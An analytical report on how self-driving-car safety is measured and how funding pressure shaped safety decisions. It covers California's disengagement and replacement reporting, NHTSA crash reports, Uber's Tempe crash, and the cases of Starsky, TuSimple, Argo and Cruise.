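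Several companies with outside investors did the opposite of what the theory predicts. Cruise tested on some of the most difficult streets in the state, which presumably hurt its disengagement rate, and advertised their difficulty. Aurora largely stopped competing on the rate. Its cars covered 39,729 test miles on public roads in 2019, but a person drove most of them, and only 13,429 were fully autonomous. Instead, it ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day. Nuro reported a rate less than a third as good as the previous year's while preparing a robotaxi service with Uber.

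These cases make it unlikely that every company was trying to make its disengagement figures look better. They can't rule out less obvious manipulation, because the reports wouldn't show a takeover that came too late, or one that a company wrongly classed as unnecessary, unless the car crashed.

### The companies' objections

The companies that ranked highest on the metric were among its harshest critics, so their complaints were not simply excuses for poor results. Waymo said in 2020 that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities and did not distinguish that system from others. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and its chief technology officer at the time, called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and said it was a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Vogt wanted regulators to review large amounts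 of raw video, and Urmson wanted agencies to talk regularly with the companies.

Either suggestion might have given the DMV more information, but the public would have learned little. In 2018, in Automotive Testing Technology International, Consumer Watchdog defended disengagement and crash reports together as the public's way of learning about the technology. In 2020, Claims Journal described the disengagement reports as the only standardised measure of the technology that Americans could see.

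Separately, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies to tell the DMV within ten days about any test-car crash that caused damage or injury. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which the disengagement reports supplied. Abolishing those reports without a replacement would have made the crash reports less useful too.

Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer who specialises in autonomy, thought some of the objections valid and others "disingenuous". Companies that complained of missing context could have supplied more of it. He pointed out that the rule already required companies to describe the circumstances of each disengagement, and that they were not doing so adequately.

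### Cruise's remote assistance

Cruise's case shows that a good disengagement rate could reveal little about how much a company depended on people. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise stopped its driverless service, The New York Times reported that Cruise workers had intervened to help the cars every 2.5 to five miles, citing two people familiar with the company's operations. In a passage circulated by Nexa (2023), an Italian internet research centre, the newspaper also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

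Vogt, by then Cruise's chief executive, replied on an internet forum. He accepted a figure of one session every four to five miles, but said it counted the car's requests for help. The car often requested help before it was clear that it needed any, and solved many of the problems before a person had looked at them, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Teslarati quoted Vogt as saying that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At an average speed of ten miles an hour, that is roughly 30 to 65 seconds per session.

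The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise said it employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that these assistants gave the cars directions but did not steer them. The newspaper's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is consistent with this because it covered a much larger operations staff.

One remote-assistance session every four to five miles is more than 5,000 times as frequent as one disengagement every 28,520 miles. Both rates can be accurate, because the disengagement rate covers failures and takeovers that safety required in test cars in 2020, while the remote-assistance rate is for a driverless service in 2023 and includes requests that needed no answer. A car that stops at a confusing junction and requests help may be behaving as a cautious engineer would want.

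But an investor or a city official who knew only the first number would have badly misjudged how much human help the cars used, and therefore part of the cost of the service. Cruise did not have to publish the second number. Vogt argued that 2% to 4% was already so low that reducing it further would save little money, but outsiders could not check that claim either.

### Why test miles cannot settle the matter

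Deaths are too rare to be a practical measure, although counting them would avoid most of these arguments about definitions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a 2016 calculation by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. They found that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers.

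The arithmetic is short. American drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about

e^(−1.09·n / 100,000,000)

That chance falls to 5% when n reaches 275 million. A fleet that drives that far without a death is therefore unlikely to be worse than human drivers. If there is one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

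A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The industry's test fleet in California would take about 30 years at its 2025 pace. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so the equivalent distance for injuries is only about 4 million miles. Waymo's later comparisons with human drivers use injury crashes as a main measure.

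A young company that removes its safety drivers after a few million test miles has not driven enough to show that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers do. It has to base its safety threshold on simulation, less serious events and its managers' judgement. A company under financial pressure could therefore accept weaker evidence, and a figure like miles per disengagement can make that evidence look stronger than it is.

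### What replaced the reports in 2026

The DMV abolished disengagement reporting in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. It accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements were discretionary or routine and had less to do with safety than other events the DMV could count. Companies must now report the following instead:

| Report | What triggers it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
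| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | Testing only |
| Miles driven | All driving in automated mode | Testing and deployment |
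| Crash | The federal reporting criteria | Testing and deployment |

Companies had 120 days to begin most of the new reports. Counted from the day of adoption, that period ended in late August 2026.

The biggest improvement is that the reports now cover paid service. The DMV had previously learned of stranded robotaxis from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must now tell it where each one stopped, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They would have to report stoppages like those of December 2025, when a large power cut in San Francisco put the traffic lights out and left Waymo cars stopped on the roads.

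The braking measure is also harder to manipulate because it depends on numbers that the car records. But the DMV set a 35 mph minimum so that companies would not have to report harmless braking at low speeds, and this leaves out many of the city streets where robotaxis meet pedestrians.

The system-failure report still depends on judgement. A company has to decide whether the test driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful, and a similar decision made the old disengagement rates incomparable. It is unclear, for example, whether a malfunction has occurred if every component works as designed but the software misjudges a cyclist.

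The new reports, like the old ones, omit routine remote assistance. If an employee's advice gets a stopped car moving again, the stop does not count as an immobilisation, because nobody has had to retrieve or drive the car. Cruise's figure of one session every four to five miles would not appear in either set of reports.

### Federal crash reports

NHTSA began requiring crash reports in June 2021 through a Standing General Order served on 108 companies (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). The order applies to manufacturers and operators of self-driving cars and, with looser criteria, to driver-assistance systems that still need an attentive driver. It covers both testing and paid service in every state.

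A company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash because the software had disengaged, or the safety driver had taken over, just before the impact. Under the NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

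NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. For self-driving cars the main changes were these.

| Result of the crash | Earlier rule | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| An airbag opens or a vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | Report within five days |
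| Anything less serious | Report every crash monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car was the only vehicle involved, or it struck something |

Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when nothing has happened, and usually only one company reports each crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often didn't follow up until several days later. NHTSA expected the paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

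Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, welcomed the programme's survival, as advisers to the incoming president had reportedly wanted to abolish it. But it objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that failed to report crashes. The change also means that totals from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. If another driver bumps into a robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the crash no longer counts, so totals can fall without the cars becoming any safer.

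Crash reports are harder to manipulate than disengagement rates because a collision is a physical event, often with witnesses, and a company that conceals one risks a fine. But a company can still leave information out of its reports, as Cruise did after its cars' worst crash, in October 2023.

Their larger weakness is that companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far they drive. NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that a company may report more crashes than another simply because its cars drive many more miles. The agency has considered requiring fleet sizes and mileage in a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. California's new mileage reports make it possible to calculate crash rates for both paid and test driving, but only in that state.

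## Uber, Starsky, TuSimple and Argo AI, 2016 to 2022

Uber's self-driving unit, Starsky Robotics, TuSimple and Argo AI each depended on a different kind of backer that could stop funding it. Uber's unit answered to a chief executive who had considered closing it. Starsky needed new money from venture capitalists. TuSimple had sold shares to the public, and Ford and Volkswagen owned most of Argo. Uber left by far the fullest record, because one of its cars killed a pedestrian and federal investigators examined the organisation as well as the car.

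### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV in automated mode hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which had fitted it with its own sensors and software. The safety driver was alone in the car and was streaming a television show on her phone.

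The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It then reclassified her repeatedly, but never as a pedestrian.

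| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
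| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the emergency begins, but the car does not brake hard |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and the usual behaviour of objects of that kind. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, so it lost the positions that together would have shown her moving steadily across the road. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object would not move.

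Uber ATG's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although ATG knew that people did this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers.

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer steer around Herzberg. ATG had programmed the software to delay its response by one second whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² per second. ATG said it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. ATG relied on the safety driver to take over, although nothing alerted her that the delay had begun. After that second,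 the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, which is what happened in Tempe.

The car would probably have hit Herzberg even without the delay. The software let deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² per second, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Also raising the limit to 20 m/s² per second, as ATG later did, would have reduced it to about 23 mph, a speed at which pedestrians are much more likely to survive. To avoid her completely, the software had to recognise her sooner. ATG later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and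 braked in time.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system. ATG switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo's radar and ATG's might interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo and a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, suggest that the factory system would have prevented the collision or reduced its severity.

This left the safety driver as the main safeguard. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. But people are very poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the automation improves. ATG had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules.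 Under its policy, all 18 should have been dismissed, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the others.

ATG had a team working on the system's technical safety, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, but it had no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager, so one person both ran the test fleet and judged its risks. NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash, through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and too little protection against their inattention. It also criticised Arizona, which did not require a company testing with a safety driver to submit a safety plan. None of NTSB's findings concerned ATG's finances.

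### One safety driver instead of two

When the safety driver in the Tempe crash started work in 2017, ATG's test cars carried a driver who watched the road and a second person in the passenger seat who logged unusual events on a laptop. That September and October, ATG gave both jobs to the driver and replaced the laptop with a tablet that was easier to use. ATG told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles.

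ATG is unlikely to have made the change to save wages. Business Insider reported in late 2018, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, that ATG was spending $600 million a year, or closer to $1 billion by some accounts. Doubling its 254 safety drivers in Tempe would have cost about $15 million a year, assuming $60,000 per driver. But hiring them would have taken time, and each needed at least three weeks of training. With one person per car, the existing staff could cover up to twice as many miles immediately.

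A couple of days before the crash, one of the lead safety drivers emailed a list of grievances to Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG. Business Insider reported that the drivers' main complaint was the loss of the second person. The remaining driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet, which one software engineer compared to watching a phone 10% to 15% of the time.

Robbie Miller, a manager, also wrote to executives that week, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). He wanted two people in each car again. Smart Cities Dive reported that he also thought ATG could cut its test fleet by up to 85% and still get the data it needed. If he was right, ATG had given up a safeguard to drive miles that produced little useful data. Uber, however, valued those miles highly as a measure of progress.

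### A test ride for the chief executive

ATG's managers had a strong reason to want visible progress. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the unit. He then came to see it as important to Uber's future, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018), but the Arizona team still saw his visit, planned for around April 2018, as a critical chance to impress him. ATG also aimed to start a driverless service by the end of that year, according to Autofile (2018), a New Zealand trade publication summarising the same reporting.

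ATG's technology was far from ready. Wakabayashi (2018), in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, reported that in March 2018 ATG was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Its average must have been below 13 miles, though some later accounts, including Boing Boing's, gave that figure as the average. The cars had still improved from a year earlier, when safety drivers were taking control about once a mile, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*.

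Waymo's figure of about 5,600 miles for 2017 was more than 400 times ATG's target. In a statement to Time magazine, which *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance* reproduces, Uber raised the usual objections that roads and definitions differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Regardless of how competitors perform, a car that needs help every few miles is also far from driving alone.

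The most serious allegation about the test ride is that ATG's engineers turned off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. According to Business Insider, several engineers announced the change by email two days after a November 2017 product document asked them to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. A few weeks later, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

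The email gave safety as the reason, stating that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers and that the safety driver would deal with any real emergency. Employees told Business Insider that gentler responses also made the ride smoother, and that ATG's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would close the unit and end their highly paid jobs. Directors earned around $1 million a year.

Two days is very little time for a new product goal to change a decision about emergency braking, and false alarms were a real technical problem, so the engineers may have meant what they wrote. Some employees blamed poor communication, which could leave one team unaware that another had disabled a feature. But the engineers' argument depended on an alert safety driver, and ATG had just removed the second person and given the remaining driver more to do.

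In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Brad Templeton, an early consultant to Google's self-driving car project, put most of the blame on how ATG chose and managed its safety drivers. He argued that the software was a secondary cause because all prototypes make dangerous mistakes. The NTSB's timings largely support him, because an attentive driver could have stopped the car despite all its software errors.

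ATG also paid some employees bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had received them and that it had since abolished them. In its safety report, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", like the one Urmson saw in disengagement rates. Such incentives encourage the window dressing that Cornelli and Yosha's model predicts, although ATG had to impress its parent company rather than an outside investor.

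### What Uber changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its permission. It closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing on 20 December under much stricter rules, which the NTSB described.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
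| Test route | An 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, among other places | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
| Emergency braking | After a one-second delay, and hard only if it would prevent a collision | Without the delay, even if it would only soften the impact |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off | On |
| Checks on drivers | Occasional review of video | An immediate alert to the driver and a report to a supervisor |
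| Maximum driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Operational safety | Under the head of operations | In a separate safety department |

Any employee could now ask ATG to suspend testing over a safety concern. The software also kept an object's past positions when reclassifying it, and took jaywalkers into account.

Uber did all this while losing nearly $1 billion a quarter, so a company without profits can afford to tighten its safety threshold. Most of these measures would have been cheap before the crash too, but they slowed ATG down, which its managers had been unwilling to accept until a death forced them to.

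Uber also paid for an outside review of its safety culture and published it, which no other company had done with its safety self-assessment, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018). The reviewers recommended a safety management system, a formal method, common in aviation, of finding and controlling risks. ATG expected this to take four or five years to complete. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018) that Uber had given much more detail than was usual in the industry.

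Some of the old pressure remained. In September 2018, six months after Herzberg's death, senior managers heard at a meeting that ATG needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". Most of ATG's leaders kept their jobs, and employees told Business Insider late that year that safety testing was still weak. The NTSB was more positive a year later, concluding that the changes had begun to address the problems. In August 2020 Uber published a framework for its safety case and set up an independent advisory board (The Truth About Cars, *Slammed by the NTSB, Uber Now Promises to Make Autonomous Test Data*, 2020).

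Investors continued to back ATG after it slowed its testing. In April 2019, while ATG was still confined to its one-mile loop, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in it. But Uber gave up the business in December 2020, transferring ATG to Aurora, a competitor, and investing $400 million in Aurora as part of a deal that gave Uber a stake in the combined company. Uber's decision not to keep ATG, after years of careful testing, was much what the unit's managers had feared in 2017.

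### Starsky's investors

Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company, closed in early 2020 after about four years. It had equipped three trucks, which could move around private yards, and had once driven nine miles on a Florida highway with no one on board. Its co-founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, partly blamed investors for the failure. Gizmodo Australia, reporting on his interview with Automotive News, wrote that competitors had added features such as automatic lane changes while Starsky put its resources into safety engineering.

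Before its first run without a driver, Starsky tested its system at length and then prepared a backup for it. According to an account of the same interview in *AI Is Not Going To Drive Trucks (Or Your Classroom)* (2020), Seltz-Axmacher said that venture capitalists had trouble understanding why this cost so much, and that the work did almost nothing to help him raise more money. He made a similar complaint in his March 2020 essay "The End of Starsky Robotics", where he put most of the blame on timing and added that machine learning had not lived up to its promise.

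This is one founder's account, and saying that investors didn't value safety is a more flattering way to explain a company's failure than most. Investors may have doubted that three trucks could grow into a profitable business. Starsky had published a safety self-assessment, but according to NHTSA, so had Waymo, Nuro and Zoox, and all three found money to continue.

Even if Seltz-Axmacher is right, his company ran out of money without lowering its safety threshold to please anyone. Investors who prefer visible features could still make the industry less safe, because careful companies would close and less careful ones would survive. This effect would be hard to detect by examining the surviving companies, because their managers may never have cut a safeguard.

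### TuSimple's listing and crash

TuSimple also developed self-driving trucks. It listed on the Nasdaq in April 2021 and raised more than $1 billion. That December, one of its trucks drove about 80 miles through Arizona at night with nobody on board. TuSimple carried out the run with the state's transport department and the police, according to SCDigest's *TuSimple Accident Raises Concerns* (2022).

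On 6 April 2022, another TuSimple truck, this time with a safety driver and an engineer in the cab, suddenly turned left on a highway in Tucson. It crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier, but nobody was hurt. According to an internal report seen by The Wall Street Journal, someone in the cab had not restarted the system properly before switching it on, so the truck carried out an outdated command. The Drive's *TuSimple's Self-Driving Semi Truck Crash Veers Into Renewed Scrutiny* reports that the command was two and a half minutes old.

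TuSimple blamed human error and described the damage as a minor scrape, though the truck was travelling at 65 mph when it began the turn. Koopman disagreed with the company in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022). He thought the people in the cab were serving as a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who take the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong. The operators apparently did make a mistake, but software that deleted old steering commands would have made it harmless.

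More than a dozen former employees spoke to the Journal, which reported concerns that TuSimple was "risking safety on public roads" in its hurry to bring driverless trucks to market. A former safety engineer had already sued the company, alleging that it retaliated against him for refusing to approve work that did not meet safety standards. TuSimple denied wrongdoing.

Xiaodi Hou, the chief executive, took responsibility for the crash on a call with financial analysts but called it a "correctable flaw" that did not change the business, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. TuSimple later said it had halted operations after the crash and made improvements following an internal review. TuSimple (2023) announced in March that the federal truck safety agency had closed its investigation without a penalty and that NHTSA had not opened one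 of its own.

SCDigest wrote that TuSimple did not report the crash until a government filing in June, while the company said it had reported it in a timely way. The truck safety agency knew about the crash by 26 May, when it mentioned the accident in a letter to TuSimple.

The agency closed its investigation without finding a violation by TuSimple that it was prepared to punish. That is little evidence about whether the company was hurrying, because no federal rule set a minimum standard for driving software. But nobody has produced a document or a witness linking the faulty restart procedure to the stock listing or the driverless run. TuSimple was not short of cash, so if its managers were in a hurry, they were more likely to be worried about their promises to shareholders or about competitors.

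### Why Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo

Argo AI had a reputation for careful work, so it is a test of whether such a company could keep its funding. Bryan Salesky, its co-founder and chief executive, wrote in 2017 that people who expected self-driving cars to fill city streets within a few years either did not know the technology well or were not committed to introducing it safely. Ford had expected to bring the technology to market by 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive. Argo missed that date and did not remove the safety drivers from its cars in Miami and Austin until 2022 (The Verge Today, 2022).

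That is consistent with a strict safety threshold, but also with software that was not ready. No federal investigation examined Argo's internal decisions as the NTSB examined Uber's, so Argo's reputation for safety remains largely untested.

Argo had much more money than Starsky. Ford committed $1 billion over five years in 2017. In 2020, Volkswagen agreed to contribute $1 billion in cash and its European self-driving unit, valued at $1.6 billion. Each then owned 39% of Argo, which was valued at about $7.5 billion, according to Quartz. In 2022 both stopped funding Argo, and it closed. It had more than 2,000 employees.

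Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable self-driving cars in large numbers were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself. He did not blame Argo's closure on safety or excessive caution. Ford preferred to spend its money on driver-assistance systems that it could sell much sooner. Doug Field, who ran Ford's technology development, called a robotaxi for dense cities "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Raymunt, 2022). Ford also seems to have had trouble finding new investors for Argo, according to The Truth About Cars' *Argo AI Shuts Down*. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion of its investment and lost $827 million that quarter.

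Careful work evidently did not protect Argo, but there is no sign that it led Ford to stop funding the company. Ford had lowered its estimate of the value of continuing Argo, and a good safety record could not raise that estimate enough. A faster launch might have brought in some revenue, but probably too little to change Ford's mind about a market it believed was many years away.

Argo's closure gave managers at other companies a reason to worry. A profitable parent company looks like a secure source of funding, and Argo had two. If those managers concluded that even a careful launch would not guarantee their next instalment of funding, they would have seen a greater risk of losing funding during a delay and found waiting less attractive.

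### Which decisions can be tied to funding

Uber is the only one of these companies with evidence linking this kind of pressure to specific safety decisions. The evidence is stronger for the cut from two safety drivers to one, which removed a safeguard, because ATG itself told investigators that it wanted more test vehicles. Former and current employees linked that wish to the threat of closure. But ATG was also far behind Waymo, and the evidence doesn't show how much of the motive was fear of losing funding and how much was fear of losing the race. The evidence is weaker for the braking decision. Its timing is suspicious and some employees suspected the motive, but the engineers gave a technical reason that may have been sincere.

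TuSimple faced investors' expectations, complaints of haste and a crash in the same period, but no evidence shows that the expectations caused the complaints or the crash. Starsky and Argo both lost their funding, and neither is known to have weakened a safeguard to keep it. If Seltz-Axmacher is right about his investors, Starsky is an example of investors choosing which companies to fund, rather than of funding pressure changing a company's decisions.

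## How Cruise was funded and how it removed the driver, 2016 to September 2023

As a listed company, General Motors (GM) had to publish how it funded Cruise, so outsiders know far more about Cruise's funding than about most other robotaxi companies' funding. One investor promised to pay $1.35 billion only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. Cruise is therefore a good case for testing whether staged funding hurries a company into driverless operation.

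| Date | Money | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | GM buys Cruise for $1 billion | Testing with safety drivers |
| 2018 | SoftBank's Vision Fund agrees to pay $900 million at once and $1.35 billion later; GM adds $1.1 billion and Honda $750 million | GM plans a robotaxi service for 2019 |
| 2021 | Cruise raises $2.7 billion, including $1 billion from GM | Driverless rides begin in San Francisco, but not for the public |
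| February 2022 | Cruise announces that it has reached SoftBank's milestone | Free driverless rides for the public |
| March 2022 | GM buys SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and takes over the $1.35 billion payment | |
| June 2022 | | Paid driverless rides |
| Late 2022 | GM is spending about $410 million a quarter | About 70 robotaxis in San Francisco |
| September 2023 | GM is spending about $590 million a quarter | About 400 driverless cars, half of them in San Francisco |

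### A $1.35 billion milestone

Kyle Vogt started Cruise in 2013 and sold it to GM in 2016, when it had about 40 employees. *Driven in the Valley* (Griffith, 2016) reported that GM left Cruise considerable independence to preserve its fast-moving start-up culture. GM also gave Cruise's employees GM shares, some of which depended on technology and commercialisation milestones, according to GM's annual report for 2022 (*Form 10-K*). This gave employees a personal financial reason to reach milestones two years before any outside investor set one.

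In May 2018, the Vision Fund, a large technology fund run by the Japanese company SoftBank, agreed to invest in Cruise. General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), a notice to shareholders, sets out the terms. The fund would pay $900 million at once for 10.9% of Cruise, and $1.35 billion more when the cars were "ready for commercial deployment", which would raise its stake to 19.6%. The deal valued Cruise at $11.5 billion. The notice does not explain what would count as ready or who would decide.

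SoftBank's claim as a preferred shareholder was small compared with Cruise's valuation, so the contract gave GM little of the incentive to gamble that Broughman and Wansley describe. SoftBank had also agreed to stay for seven years. Michael Ronen, one of its managers, called seven years a good benchmark for how long the technology would need to get close to maturity (Korosec, 2018, *SoftBank Will Invest $2.25 Billion in GM’s Self-Driving Car Unit Cruise*).

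GM missed its 2019 launch date by more than two years, and SoftBank withheld its $1.35 billion instalment while Cruise kept testing. If Cruise's managers had been willing to cut corners to get the money, they could have tried to declare the cars ready much sooner. Cruise could wait because it had raised money elsewhere. General Motors reported that Honda bought 5.7% of Cruise, and Microsoft and Walmart joined the 2021 funding round.

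### SoftBank never paid the second instalment

In Cruise's *Welcome, Riders* (1 February 2022), Vogt wrote that the company was opening its driverless cars to the public and had "officially hit" SoftBank's milestone. He described it as the point when Cruise "started operating fully driverless cars". That is easier to meet than the wording in GM's 2018 notice, and Cruise did not yet have permission to charge for driverless rides. Vogt may only have been writing loosely, and a car can be ready for a paid service before a regulator allows one. But when a milestone is this vague, deciding whether it has been met depends heavily on the judgement of people who want the money.

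Some news reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *GM's Cruise autonomous vehicle unit raises $1.35B from SoftBank* (2022), treated the money as already received. Lee and Jin (2022) wrote more carefully in *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis* that SoftBank had agreed to invest it.

SoftBank never made the $1.35 billion investment. Six weeks later GM bought SoftBank's whole stake and promised to invest the money itself, according to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2022). GM's annual report confirms that it then made the investment "in place of SoftBank". GM now owned about 80% of Cruise.

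SoftBank had invested a total of about $1.2 billion in Cruise, according to a source in a Reuters report republished by PE Insights, so it made a profit of about $900 million. It was selling assets at the time because it had heavy debts and many of its other investments had lost value, so its exit is weak evidence that it had lost faith in Cruise. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said in *GM Announces Additional Investment in Cruise* (2022) that the purchase simplified Cruise's ownership and gave both companies "maximum flexibility" in bringing the technology to market.

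### The dispute over a stock listing

The buyout also ended an argument about whether Cruise should sell shares to the public. Dan Ammann, a former president of GM, had been Cruise's chief executive since 2019 and left abruptly in December 2021. One person told Reuters that GM had dismissed him, and another said that he and GM disagreed over when to list Cruise. *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that Ammann had also resisted helping with driver-assistance features in GM's own cars, as Barra wanted. TechYes (2023) reported that Ammann wanted to concentrate on robotaxis, while Barra wanted Cruise's technology in Cadillacs too. These explanations are compatible, and none involves safety.

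Vogt, who had been Cruise's president and chief technology officer, returned to the top job. He was in charge when the public got its first driverless rides, but Cruise had begun driverless operation before Ammann left. GM dates the driverless service to September 2021, and Vogt took his first driverless ride around November. Ammann had hoped to get permission to charge for driverless rides early in 2022, according to Lee and Jin. So Vogt's promotion can't explain the decision to remove the driver, though it may explain how quickly the fleet grew afterwards.

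Vogt called a stock listing "a major distraction" and said Cruise had plenty of cash. Until March 2022, employees could not fully earn their Cruise shares without an event such as a listing or sale. GM then dropped that condition and offered to buy employees' shares every quarter, spending about $600 million on them that year. This relieved one of the pressures in a venture carveout, the need for a listing or sale to reward employees. But the share price still depended on what Cruise seemed to be worth, so employees still gained from visible progress.

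### Paid rides, spending and revenue targets

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, according to GM's annual report. Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to*, gives February 2022, but Vogt's announcement that month described the rides as "free, for now". The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Issues Proposal To Authorize First Deployment* scheduled the vote on a paid service for 2 June at the earliest, and the commission approved the service that day.

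Cruise charged an average of $10.50 a ride in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Cruise Grew Fast and Angered Regulators. Now It's Dealing With the Fallout* (2023). GM was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, 42% more than a year earlier. If each of Cruise's 400 cars had given 20 rides a day, the company would have collected about $31 million a year in fares, a little over 1% of what GM was spending.

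The cars were also a small part of the cost. At $150,000 to $200,000 each, all 400 cost less than GM spent on Cruise in two weeks. GM could afford this spending. In 2022 it made a profit of $9.9 billion and spent $2.5 billion buying back its own shares, slightly more than it was spending on Cruise a year later.

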